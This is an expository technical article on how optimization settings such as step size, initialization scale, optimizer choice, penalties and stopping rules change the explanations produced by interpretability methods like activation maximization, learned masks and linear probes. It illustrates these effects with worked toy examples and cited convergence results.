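# Hyperparameter sensitivity of optimization-based interpretability methods

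## What do these methods optimize, and what must their user choose?

Interpretability research tries to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Many of its methods use optimization. A researcher chooses a quantity, such as the response of one part of the network, and a program adjusts an image, a mask or a small classifier until the quantity is as large or as small as the program can make it. The result serves as the explanation. Before running the program, the researcher must choose the method's settings, called hyperparameters, such as where the search starts and when it ends. One complete choice of these settings is a configuration. A method is sensitive to its hyperparameters if a different but equally reasonable configuration produces a noticeably different explanation of the same network.

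In the cases below, the network stays the same and only the procedure for explaining it varies. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) instead examines training settings. Each configuration there produces a new model, so the explanations may differ simply because the models do.

### Networks, gradients and steps

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units, often called neurons. A typical unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last has one unit per class. The softmax function turns the last layer's activations into probabilities that add up to 1. Training sets the weights, and researchers usually apply interpretability methods afterwards, without changing them.

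With the weights fixed, a unit's activation depends only on the input x, so one can write it as a(x). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, which makes a(x) a function of 150,000 variables. Its gradient, ∇a(x), is the list of its slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation rises when one variable increases and the others stay put, and the list as a whole points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient ascent follows that direction in small steps:

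x ← x + η∇a(x)

The arrow means "replace x by", and η is the step size, or learning rate. Gradient descent uses a minus sign instead of the plus to make a quantity smaller.

A one-variable example shows how the step size and the number of steps affect the result. The function a(x) = −(x − 3)² has a single peak at x = 3. If the search starts at x = 0, the slope there is 6, so with η = 0.1 the first step leads to 0.6 and the second to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after ten steps the search has reached about 2.68. With η = 1, the first step overshoots to 6, the second returns to 0, and the search alternates between these two points forever. A user who stops too early or uses too large a step therefore reports the wrong location for the peak, even though the function has only one.

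The user therefore chooses a step size and a stopping rule, which may be a fixed number of steps or a threshold that the activation has to reach. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that any gradient method requires these two choices, and they use 1,000 steps for all their images. The user also chooses a starting point, which may be an average of real photographs but more often consists of random numbers. Random numbers require two more settings, the initialization scale and the random seed. The initialization scale is the typical size of the numbers, and raising it changes the starting image from a nearly uniform grey to strong noise. The random seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, so that a later run can repeat an earlier one exactly.

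The user also chooses an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent bases each step on the current gradient alone. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, usually about 0.9, to each new one. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) compares this to a ball gathering speed as it rolls downhill. Adam keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which makes step sizes more even between variables with large and small gradients. L-BFGS uses the last few steps and gradients to estimate how the function curves, and corrects the next step accordingly.

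The effect of a step size η depends on the optimizer. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for Adam's update, which imply that the first step moves almost every variable by η, regardless of the gradient's size. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by η, so with the same η its first step could be a thousand times longer or shorter.

### Three objectives

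Activation maximization synthesizes an image from scratch to show what a chosen unit responds to. Existing photographs that excite the unit are harder to interpret, because a photograph of a bird on a branch leaves open whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which starts from a random image and increases the unit's activation a(x) by gradient ascent, with a step size that the user finds by trial. Maximizing a(x) alone tends to give fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but that a person can't recognize as anything. Most versions therefore subtract a penalty R(x). A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images.

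A learned mask explains one prediction about one photograph. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal stops the classifier from recognising the original class. This is a form of attribution, the family of methods that score each part of an input for its contribution to the output. The mask m holds a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0 replaces it completely, for example with a blurred version of the image. The program minimizes the class score of the altered photograph plus a penalty λ for every pixel it removes. *NeuroMask* (2019) shows such a search in progress, with a mask that starts from uniform random values, looks like white noise at step 0, and has begun to concentrate on the relevant part of the image by step 600.

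A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations h of a layer inside the network. To train one, the researcher runs many labelled examples through the network, leaving the inputs unchanged, and records h for each. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed ResNet-50, an image classifier built from sixteen blocks. Their probes misclassified 94% of validation images when trained on the first block's output and 31% when trained on the last block's.

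| | Activation maximization | Learned mask | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | An image x | A mask m over a given image x₀ | Weights W and offsets b |
| Objective | Maximize a(x) − R(x) | Minimize λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x₀; m)) | Minimize the average of −log p, with p taken from softmax(Wh + b) |
| What it returns | An image | A heatmap | An accuracy and a direction |

In the mask's objective, Φ(x₀; m) is the photograph as altered by the mask, f is the score of the class in question, and ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount removed. Unlike the other methods, the probe returns two things, a classification error and a weight vector. Alain and Bengio wanted the error. Others also read the weight vector as the direction in activation space along which the network represents the property. For a probe with two classes, the predicted odds change fastest along this probe direction.

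Much recent work applies the same approach to larger objects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large set. Its training minimizes reconstruction error, with either a penalty or a limit on the number of active features. Circuit discovery scores the connections inside a network and keeps a small set that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. Some attribution methods only average over random samples, without any search, but they also have settings.

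### Search settings and objective settings

Fong and Vedaldi list all their defaults, which makes their method a convenient example. They use Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 for 300 iterations, and start from a centred circular mask just large enough to suppress the class score by 99% relative to a fully blurred image. These four choices are search settings, which affect how the program looks for an optimum but not what counts as one.

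The other defaults are objective settings, which change the quantity that the program optimizes. The penalty for removed pixels, λ, is 10⁻⁴, and a second penalty of 10⁻² applies to ragged edges. The blur has a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. The mask has only 28 by 28 cells, which the program enlarges and smooths. The program also shifts the photograph at random by up to three pixels so that the mask cannot depend on exact positions. Leaving the edge penalty aside, removing a cell at λ = 10⁻⁴ improves the objective only if it lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001. A higher λ raises this threshold, so the program searches for parts of the image with a larger effect on the class probability.

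So a change in the heatmap means something different in each case. If two seeds produce different heatmaps, the search has not found a single answer. Perhaps one run stopped too soon, or perhaps the objective has several solutions that are about equally good (the next section explains how this happens). If two blur strengths produce different heatmaps, the user has asked two questions, "what if this region were slightly out of focus?" and "what if it were gone?", and both answers may be right. A user who had no reason to prefer one strength still doesn't know which heatmap to use. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, vary the iteration count, the seed and the blur radius of this method and treat all three as sources of sensitivity. That is fair for a user who took the defaults without thinking, but someone who wants to know what went wrong needs to consider the blur radius separately.

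The distinction also affects how to read definitions of stability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines stability as robustness to changes in variables that should not affect the results, and gives random seeds and small hyperparameter changes as examples. Seeds clearly fit this definition, but a penalty weight fits it only if the researcher's claim is meant to hold over a range of weights.

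A setting's position in the code doesn't always show whether it belongs to the objective or the search. Zhu and Cangelosi describe an image by its frequencies instead of its pixels. This is a search setting because the available images and the best one among them stay the same, though it can change which optimum the program reaches. Their program also shifts, scales or rotates the image at random before each step. That changes the objective, because the best image must now excite the unit under all these transformations. Nguyen and colleagues describe a variant of activation maximization that blurs the image a little at every update. The formula contains no penalty, but the blur has much the same effect as a penalty because it restricts the images that can result.

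Removing a setting from the objective does not always remove the choice behind it. A later version of the mask method drops λ and fixes the area of the mask in advance. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this avoids sensitivity to λ, but the user now has to choose the area. That is probably an improvement, since people can understand what "the most important tenth of the image" means, but the mask will still depend on the area chosen.

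### Four things that can change

Two runs of a mask method on the same photograph may differ in four ways. The raw output, which is the pixel values of the heatmap, may differ. The heatmaps may also differ in a quality score such as Deletion, which measures how quickly the class probability falls as pixels are set to zero in order of their importance in the heatmap. The ranking may differ, so that another region comes out on top. Finally, a person looking at the heatmaps may draw a different conclusion, for example that the classifier recognises the dog by its collar and not by its face.

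None of these changes implies the others. Doubling every value in a heatmap changes the raw output but not the ranking. Two probes can have equal accuracy and different directions. Bansal and colleagues tested a method that slides a square patch across the image and records how the prediction changes. When they changed the patch's 53-pixel side by one pixel, the heatmaps stayed almost identical, but the score for locating the object varied by about 10% of its mean on two standard classifiers. They also found that accuracy averaged over a whole dataset, which papers usually report, does not reflect how much individual heatmaps change.

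In their comparison of two kinds of classifier, the mask search settled within about 10 steps for classifiers trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image, while the heatmaps for ordinary classifiers kept changing with further steps. Someone comparing the two kinds by their heatmaps could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on when the search stops, which is chosen by rule of thumb.

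### Measures of similarity

Statements about how much an explanation changed rest on some measure of likeness, and four of them recur in this literature.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window. For a pair of windows with mean brightness μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

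where c and d are small constants that keep the division stable. The score for the whole image is the average over windows. Identical images score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and negative values indicate opposite patterns. Because the windows sit at matching positions, two synthesized images that show the same motif in different places can score low.

Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the values in two heatmaps. It replaces each value with its rank within its heatmap, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

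The cosine similarity of two vectors, such as probe directions u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and does not depend on their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so 0.3 is far above chance even though the angle is more than 70 degrees.

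The Jaccard index compares two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number of distinct members in the two sets combined. If two runs of a circuit method each select ten connections and have six in common, they select 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 different connections between them. The index is then 6/14, or about 0.43, although 60% of each run's connections also appear in the other. The number of connections available also matters. If the network had only twelve, two sets of ten would share at least eight, so the index would be at least 8/12, or about 0.67, even if both runs picked at random.

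## Why can one network and one objective give different explanations?

Whether two configurations return the same explanation depends mostly on how many optima the objective has. If there is only one, the search settings affect only how close a run gets to it. Other objectives have infinitely many equally good optima, several peaks of different heights, or no finite optimum. A linear probe can have one optimum, infinitely many, or none, depending on its loss, penalty and data. Activation maximization and learned masks usually have objectives with several peaks because the networks are nonlinear.

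### One optimum

Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe for two classes. The probe turns w·x into a probability, where x is an example's list of activations and w is the probe's weights, and training minimizes the average cross-entropy. Users often add a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to keep the weights small. The cross-entropy is convex, so its graph has no separate valleys, though it may have flat stretches. The penalty makes the graph curve upward in every direction, which removes the flat stretches and leaves a single minimum w*.

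Let L be the largest curvature of the objective anywhere, and μ the smallest. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that every step of gradient descent with a size η below 2/L lowers the objective, unless the run has already arrived. For step sizes up to 1/L, they also bound the distance that remains after t steps:

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)^t ‖w_0 − w*‖²

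The one-peak example in the previous section had a curvature of L = 2, so 2/L was 1, the step size at which the search jumped between 0 and 6 forever.

The starting point, the seed and the optimizer therefore have no effect on where a converged run ends. But convergence can be slow when λ is small. If no input is longer than 1, L is at most 0.25 + λ and μ is at least λ. With η = 1/L, the bound guarantees a millionfold reduction of the squared distance within about 350 steps for λ = 0.01, and within about 35,000 for λ = 0.0001. The slowest progress is in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs, where only the penalty supplies curvature and the starting point's component shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − ηλ per step. With λ = 0.0001, about two-thirds of that component remains after 1,000 steps. A user who stops then may report a probe that still contains much of the random start,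 even though the objective has only one minimum.

*Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) shows that larger steps can speed up the training of penalized probes on classes that a linear boundary separates perfectly. At ordinary step sizes, the number of steps needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the penalty strength. For small enough λ, a much larger step size reduces this to about 1/√λ, although the objective goes up and down before it settles. If the step size is well above a limit of order 1/(λ ln(1/λ)), gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point, under some further assumptions about the data.

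A step size that is too large can also make the result depend on the starting point again. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) studies data that no linear boundary separates, where the optimum is normally unique even without a penalty. Gradient descent converges from any starting point if the step size is below 2/L. Above that, a run that starts close to the optimum may still converge while one that starts further away falls into a cycle. On a synthetic dataset of 12 examples with a step size of 35, a run with every weight starting at 100 ended up alternating between two points, and one with every weight starting at 0.001 ended up in a cycle of eight. This failure is at least visible, because the loss never settles.

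### Many equally good optima

A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples perfectly in infinitely many ways. The smallest problem of this kind has two weights and one example. If the example is x = (1, 2) with a target of 5, every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 brings the squared error (w·x − 5)² to its minimum of zero.

The gradient of this error is 2(w·x − 5)x. Whatever w is, that is a multiple of x, so gradient descent can only move w parallel to (1, 2). It changes the part of w that is parallel to x until w·x = 5, and it never touches the part that is perpendicular to x. The final weights are therefore

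w_final = (1, 2) + (the part of the start perpendicular to x)

A search that starts at zero ends at (1, 2). The start (2, −1) is perpendicular to x, because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, so the search doesn't remove any of it and ends at (1, 2) + (2, −1) = (3, 1). A start a tenth as large would add a tenth as much to the endpoint.

| Optimizer | Start | End | Cosine with (1, 2) | Prediction for the new input (2, −1) |
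|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 0.71 | 5 |
| Gradient descent | (0.2, −0.1) | (1.2, 1.9) | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 0.95 | 1.67 |

All four runs fit the training example perfectly, so training error can't distinguish them. They differ on new inputs, most of all on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

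With many examples, each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training doesn't change the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of them. Gradient descent therefore ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. Step size and batch size don't affect where it ends as long as the run converges, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero. An optimizer's tendency to end at a particular one of many equally good optima is called its implicit bias.

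Other optimizers are less predictable. Natural gradient descent, for example, multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on the current weights, so its steps need not stay parallel to the data. With the same x = (1, 2), a target of 1 and a fixed starting point, Gunasekar and colleagues found that different step sizes led to different weights that all fit the target exactly.

**Initialization scale.** The rule for gradient descent also shows how much two seeds will disagree. Let m be the length of the solution reached from a zero start, and s the length of the surviving part of a random start. In a high-dimensional space, the surviving parts from two seeds are almost perpendicular, so the cosine similarity of the two results is about m²/(m² + s²). Suppose a probe has 4,096 weights and 1,000 training examples, its loss is the squared error, and m = 1. Random starting weights with a standard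 deviation of σ then give an s of about 56σ. The training error is zero for every σ, but the cosine falls from 0.997 at σ = 0.001 to 0.76 at σ = 0.01 and 0.03 at σ = 0.1, where the two results are hardly distinguishable from unrelated directions.

**The optimizer.** Adam gives a different answer because it rescales the gradient separately for each variable. In the example above, the second entry of the gradient is always twice the first. The rescaling cancels this factor of two, so both weights grow by the same amount at each step until their common value c satisfies 3c = 5. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version. If there is a perfect fit whose weights are all equal in size and match the signs of Xᵀy (the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its target), then Adam and two related optimizers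 reach it when started from zero.

They use this to construct a deliberately extreme dataset. The first feature of each example is its label, +1 or −1. The next two features are always 1, and every other feature is nonzero for only one example. When positive examples are in the majority, these adaptive optimizers give the label and the two constant features equal weight, and the resulting classifier labels every new example positive. Gradient descent started from zero classifies all new examples correctly. Someone who read the adaptive solution's weights as a measure of importance would conclude that the constants matter as much as the label. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so they could not detect the problem from the training loss.

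When the weights of several layers multiply each other, the initialization scale moves training between two regimes, as Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues show in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020). Large initial weights produce the "kernel" regime, in which the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Small ones produce the "rich" regime, in which training can change the features. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) describes the two extremes for simple linear networks. Very large initial weights lead to solutions with a small ℓ2 norm (the ordinary length), while tiny ones lead to solutions with a small ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights).

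On the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the point with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (1, 2), and the point with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 2.5), which gives the first feature zero weight. Adam's solution, (5/3, 5/3), has the smallest ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute weight). Starting from small weights is therefore a safe way to make different seeds reach similar solutions in a linear probe, but in a multilayer model it may also change which kind of solution they reach.

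Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the squared error adds λw to the gradient. Each step now multiplies the perpendicular part of w by 1 − ηλ, so that part eventually vanishes. The only optimum left is 10/(10 + λ) times (1, 2). With λ = 0.1 this is about (0.99, 1.98), regardless of the starting point or optimizer.

With η = 0.1 and a start at (2, −1), the squared error settles within a few steps, but the weights take much longer. After ten steps they are about (2.80, 1.08), and their cosine similarity with the final direction is only 0.74. After 500 steps the starting point has almost no effect on them. A stopping rule based only on the prediction error would end this run far too early.

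### No finite optimum

A probe on a large model often separates its training classes perfectly, because activations have thousands of dimensions and labelled examples are scarce. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that when data is separable and has more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions classify every training example correctly. If the loss is cross-entropy and there is no penalty on the weights, the probe has no optimum, because doubling a weight vector that already classifies every example correctly always makes the probe more confident and lowers the loss. The vector's length therefore grows without limit during training, and only its direction can converge.

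Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, determined where the direction goes. Their theorem covers any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any constant step size below 2/L. (For a loss summed over the examples, their L is the largest curvature of the loss on one example times the square of the data matrix's largest singular value.) After t steps, the weights are

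w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector for which y·(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training example, with labels y of +1 or −1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Because log t grows faster than ρ(t), the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction, which puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

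This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once w is long, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−y·(w·x)). As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary outweigh the rest by ever larger factors, and eventually only they determine the direction of w.

The probe's direction converges extremely slowly. Its error falls as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in the direction. A user who sees a loss of 0.00001 could reasonably believe the probe has finished training when its direction is still changing. A later section shows how far real probe directions move between runs.

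The starting point doesn't matter in the limit, but it can still matter at any realistic number of steps. Gradients are still weighted sums of the training inputs, so here too the part of the starting point perpendicular to those inputs never changes, though the rest of w eventually outgrows it. Suppose ŵ has length 1 and the perpendicular part has length 10. Ignoring the other contents of ρ(t), the cosine between w(t) and ŵ is 0.57 after a thousand steps and 0.81 after a million. Starting at or near zero avoids this problem.

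The stopping rule also matters. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and the end, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The weights had grown, so the classifier was more confident about the images it still got wrong. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss and stopping at the lowest held-out error would therefore select quite different points in training, and the same can happen with a probe.

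A margin is the smallest value of y·(w·x) over the training examples, divided by the size of w, so it depends on how one measures size. Gradient descent maximizes the margin for ordinary Euclidean length. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam maximizes it for the ℓ∞ norm, provided that each step uses all the examples and the step size decays suitably towards zero. If the step size decays more slowly than 1/t, Adam converges to this maximum margin in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent, which converges to its own at a logarithmic rate.

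With (1, 2) as the only training example and a label of +1, gradient descent from zero moves in the direction (1, 2) and Adam in the direction (1, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.95, as in the squared-error example. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest weight, so raising a smaller weight to match it does not increase the norm. Adam should therefore spread weight more evenly over the coordinates, though how evenly depends on the data.

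Zhang and colleagues left out the stability constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, which Adam adds to the number it divides by. Earlier work had shown that with this constant Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and approaches the ordinary maximum margin. The two results describe different stages of training. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that for small ε a run first approaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin. Then the gradients become so small that ε dominates the division, and Adam takes ordinary gradient steps. By then w is long, so changing its direction takes a lot of further movement.

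The number of steps needed to turn w grows as a power of 1/ε if the step size decays more slowly than 1/t, and exponentially if it decays as 1/t. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained after the steps had become almost pure gradient steps. The ℓ∞ result is probably the relevant one for most users, since few would run a probe long enough to see the other.

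Batch size can also change the direction Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with a batch size of one converges to the ordinary maximum-margin direction. So "trained with Adam" doesn't specify a direction unless the user also reports the batch size, step-size schedule and number of steps.

Adding even a tiny squared-weight penalty restores a single, finite optimum. Rosset and colleagues showed that the direction of this optimum approaches the ordinary maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero, a result that Soudry and colleagues recall. Adam and gradient descent would then converge to the same optimum, but with a weak penalty either may need a very large number of steps to reach it.

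### Several peaks

The objectives so far have had no separate peaks or valleys. The activation of a unit deep inside a network, as a function of the input image, can have a great many. A function of one variable is enough to show what changes:

a(x) = −(x² − 1)² + 0.2x

It has a peak of height 0.20 at x = 1.02 and a lower peak of height −0.20 at x = −0.97, with a low point between them at about x = −0.05. With small steps, gradient ascent climbs the side it starts on. A start at 0 leads to the higher peak and a start at −0.1 leads to the lower one. Once at a peak, the search gets no information about the other one. The set of starts that lead to a given peak is that peak's basin.

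Here, the initialization scale determines whether the seed matters. If the starting points are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 48% of seeds lead to the lower peak. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the boundary at −0.05 is five standard deviations from the mean, so practically every seed leads to the higher peak. This agreement between seeds doesn't show how many peaks there are. If the mean were −0.1 and the standard deviation still 0.01, nearly every seed would lead to the lower peak.

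Large steps can carry the search from one basin to another. From x = 1.6, the slope is about −9.8. With η = 0.01, the search moves gradually to the peak at 1.02. With η = 0.2, its first step lands at −0.36, on the far side of the low point, and it settles at −0.97. Both runs converge, and someone watching the activation level off would see no sign of a problem in either.

A large step size can also keep the search from settling on a peak. Near a peak with curvature c, the search settles only if η is below 2/|c|. In this example the higher peak is sharper, so its limit is 0.233, compared with 0.271 for the lower peak. With η = 0.25, a search from 0.5 eventually alternates between about 0.86 and 1.13 without reaching the peak, while a search from −0.5 settles on the lower peak. Large steps therefore favor flat peaks, which are not necessarily the highest.

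Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, analyse functions on which this selection helps. They minimize, so their functions have valleys instead of peaks, and the unwanted valley is small and sharp. From a random start, gradient descent with a suitably large step size almost surely ends in the better valley, while with a small step size it has some chance of getting stuck in the worse one. Large steps may also jump over a small region without landing in it, and the paper's lower bound on the probability of this rises with the step size. In a real neural network too, large steps that started near a minimum where small steps settled escaped it and converged elsewhere. Adding random noise to small steps did not reproduce the benefits of large ones.

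The result of gradient descent may be practically unpredictable when the step size is close to the critical value, the largest that still converges. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves this for matrix factorization, which means writing a given matrix as a product of two others. At the critical step size, arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can lead to very different end points. With a squared-weight penalty, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that don't is a fractal.

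A penalty is a weaker remedy here than it was for the probe. Subtracting λx² from a(x) eliminates the lower peak only when λ exceeds about 1.49. A penalty that large also moves the remaining peak from x = 1.02 to about x = 0.58, so the user gets a unique answer, but for a noticeably different objective. The next section examines the evidence on whether real images depend on their starting points as strongly as this toy function suggests.

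### Early stopping as a hidden penalty

Although the number of steps is a search setting, stopping a run before it converges has much the same effect as adding a penalty to the objective. This is clearest for linear regression with squared error and weights that start at zero. Suppose the objective has curvature s in some direction, and let t be the step size times the number of steps. If the steps are small, gradient descent covers a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the distance to the best fit in that direction. Ridge regression, which adds a squared-weight penalty of strength λ, covers a fraction s/(s + λ) when it runs to convergence.

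Setting λ = 1/t makes the two fractions similar. They are 0.095 and 0.091 when st = 0.1, 0.63 and 0.50 when st = 1, and 1.00 and 0.91 when st = 10. Both procedures fit the directions in which the data varies a lot and largely ignore the others. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that with λ = 1/t and infinitesimally small steps, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

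Something similar holds for logistic regression with more weights than examples. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) bound how much the early-stopped weights differ in length and angle from the weights that minimize the loss plus a squared-weight penalty. They also find that stopping early gives well-calibrated probabilities, whereas training indefinitely on separable data makes the classifier more and more overconfident, without limit.

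Early stopping resembles a squared-weight penalty, but it keeps the weights near their starting values instead of pulling them towards zero. This matters for explanations because, if the starting values are large and random, early stopping preserves randomness that the penalty would have removed.

Early stopping also makes the effect of the step size depend on the number of steps. In the regression setting, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 and 100 steps of size 0.1 both correspond to a λ of about 0.1, while 1,000 steps of size 0.1 correspond to a λ of about 0.01. A user who raises the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 to save time but still runs 1,000 steps weakens the penalty tenfold, even though the objective in the code is the same.

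## How much do synthesized images change with the starting point, step size and number of steps?

The two-peaked function in the previous section shows that the starting point can determine the result, but a real unit may not have such peaks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and found that nine random starts mostly led to the same image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied it to an image generator in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), and every search that began with random noise also ended in noise. Both teams judged the images by eye, as most researchers in this area do, so there are few measurements of how much the images change.

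### The steps of a run

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same unit at every position of the image. The copies of one unit form a channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe how they show what a channel responds to in GoogLeNet, a classifier also known as Inception-V1. They start with random noise and repeat these operations 2,560 times:

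1. Shift the image at random by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
2. Run the altered image through the network and record the channel's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the variables that describe the image.
4. Let Adam change these variables, with a step size of 0.05.

For a unit in the last layer, the user can also choose whether to maximize the class score before the softmax or the class probability after it. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximizing the score, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of all the other classes.

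Even a carefully tuned step size doesn't remove the noise that appears when an image is optimized without constraints. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand the noise's source, but they trace part of it to layers that shrink the image, for example by keeping only every second position. Each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and gradient ascent copies these patterns into the image.

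### Which constraints change the objective

| Constraint | What it does | Kind of setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Rescales the image after each step so that contrast can't grow | Objective |
| Total variation penalty | Lowers the score of images whose neighbouring pixels differ | Objective |
| Blurring the image at each step | Acts as a penalty on fine detail | Objective |
| Random shifts, rotations and rescaling | Favours images that excite the unit under all of them | Objective |
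| Blurring the gradient | Slows changes in fine detail | Search |
| Fourier parameterization | Slows changes in fine detail | Search |
| Starting image | Determines where the search begins | Search |

Erhan and colleagues kept the image's length fixed by rescaling the image after each step to the average length of the training examples. They needed to do this because a first-layer unit, before its nonlinearity, is a linear function of the pixels. Doubling an image's contrast doubles the part of the activation that depends on the image, so without a fixed length there is no finite optimum, as with the unpenalized probe in the previous section.

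The random transformations replace a(x) with its average over many slightly altered copies of x. A noise pattern that works only when every pixel is in the right place scores low on this average, while an eye or a wheel loses little when shifted by a few pixels. Penalties on fine detail are less selective because they also weaken real edges.

The Fourier parameterization describes the image by its frequencies, which range from broad gradations of light to fine texture. The image is x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z), where z contains the variables that the program adjusts, w multiplies each of them by a fixed weight, and F⁻¹ converts the resulting frequencies into pixels. The weights are smaller for higher frequencies. If the weight for frequency f is 1/f, the gradient with respect to z is scaled by 1/f, and so is the effect of any change in z on the image. With plain gradient ascent, a frequency ten times as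 high therefore changes a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient with respect to the frequency itself. Adam rescales the gradient, which cancels the first factor, so the higher frequency changes only ten times more slowly.

The parameterization has much the same effect as a penalty on fine detail in a run that stops early. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to a different optimum. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving very slowly as they multiplied the number of steps, which suggests that it hadn't converged yet. But the parameterization reduced noise even when they switched off every other constraint.

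A stricter variant, MACO, fixes the strength of every frequency in advance and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the light and dark parts fall. This excludes most images, so it changes the objective. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) compares the pixel, Fourier and MACO parameterizations in searches that start from a photograph. Adjusting pixels directly produced adversarial noise, while the Fourier version produced meaningful changes. MACO's images were slightly noisier than the Fourier ones and had less contrast. For each version, the researchers tried six penalty weights and kept the most natural-looking result.

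### Random starts

Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers, on either 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits or 12 by 12 pixel photographic patches. For each unit, they drew nine starting images with pixel values sampled uniformly between 0 and 1, then adjusted each image to raise the unit's activation until it had almost stopped rising. For third-layer units, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were similar. This surprised them because these units are highly nonlinear functions of the input. On 20 by 20 pixel patches, the searches no longer converged to a single maximum. They suspected that the method had worked earlier only because digits and very small patches are simple.

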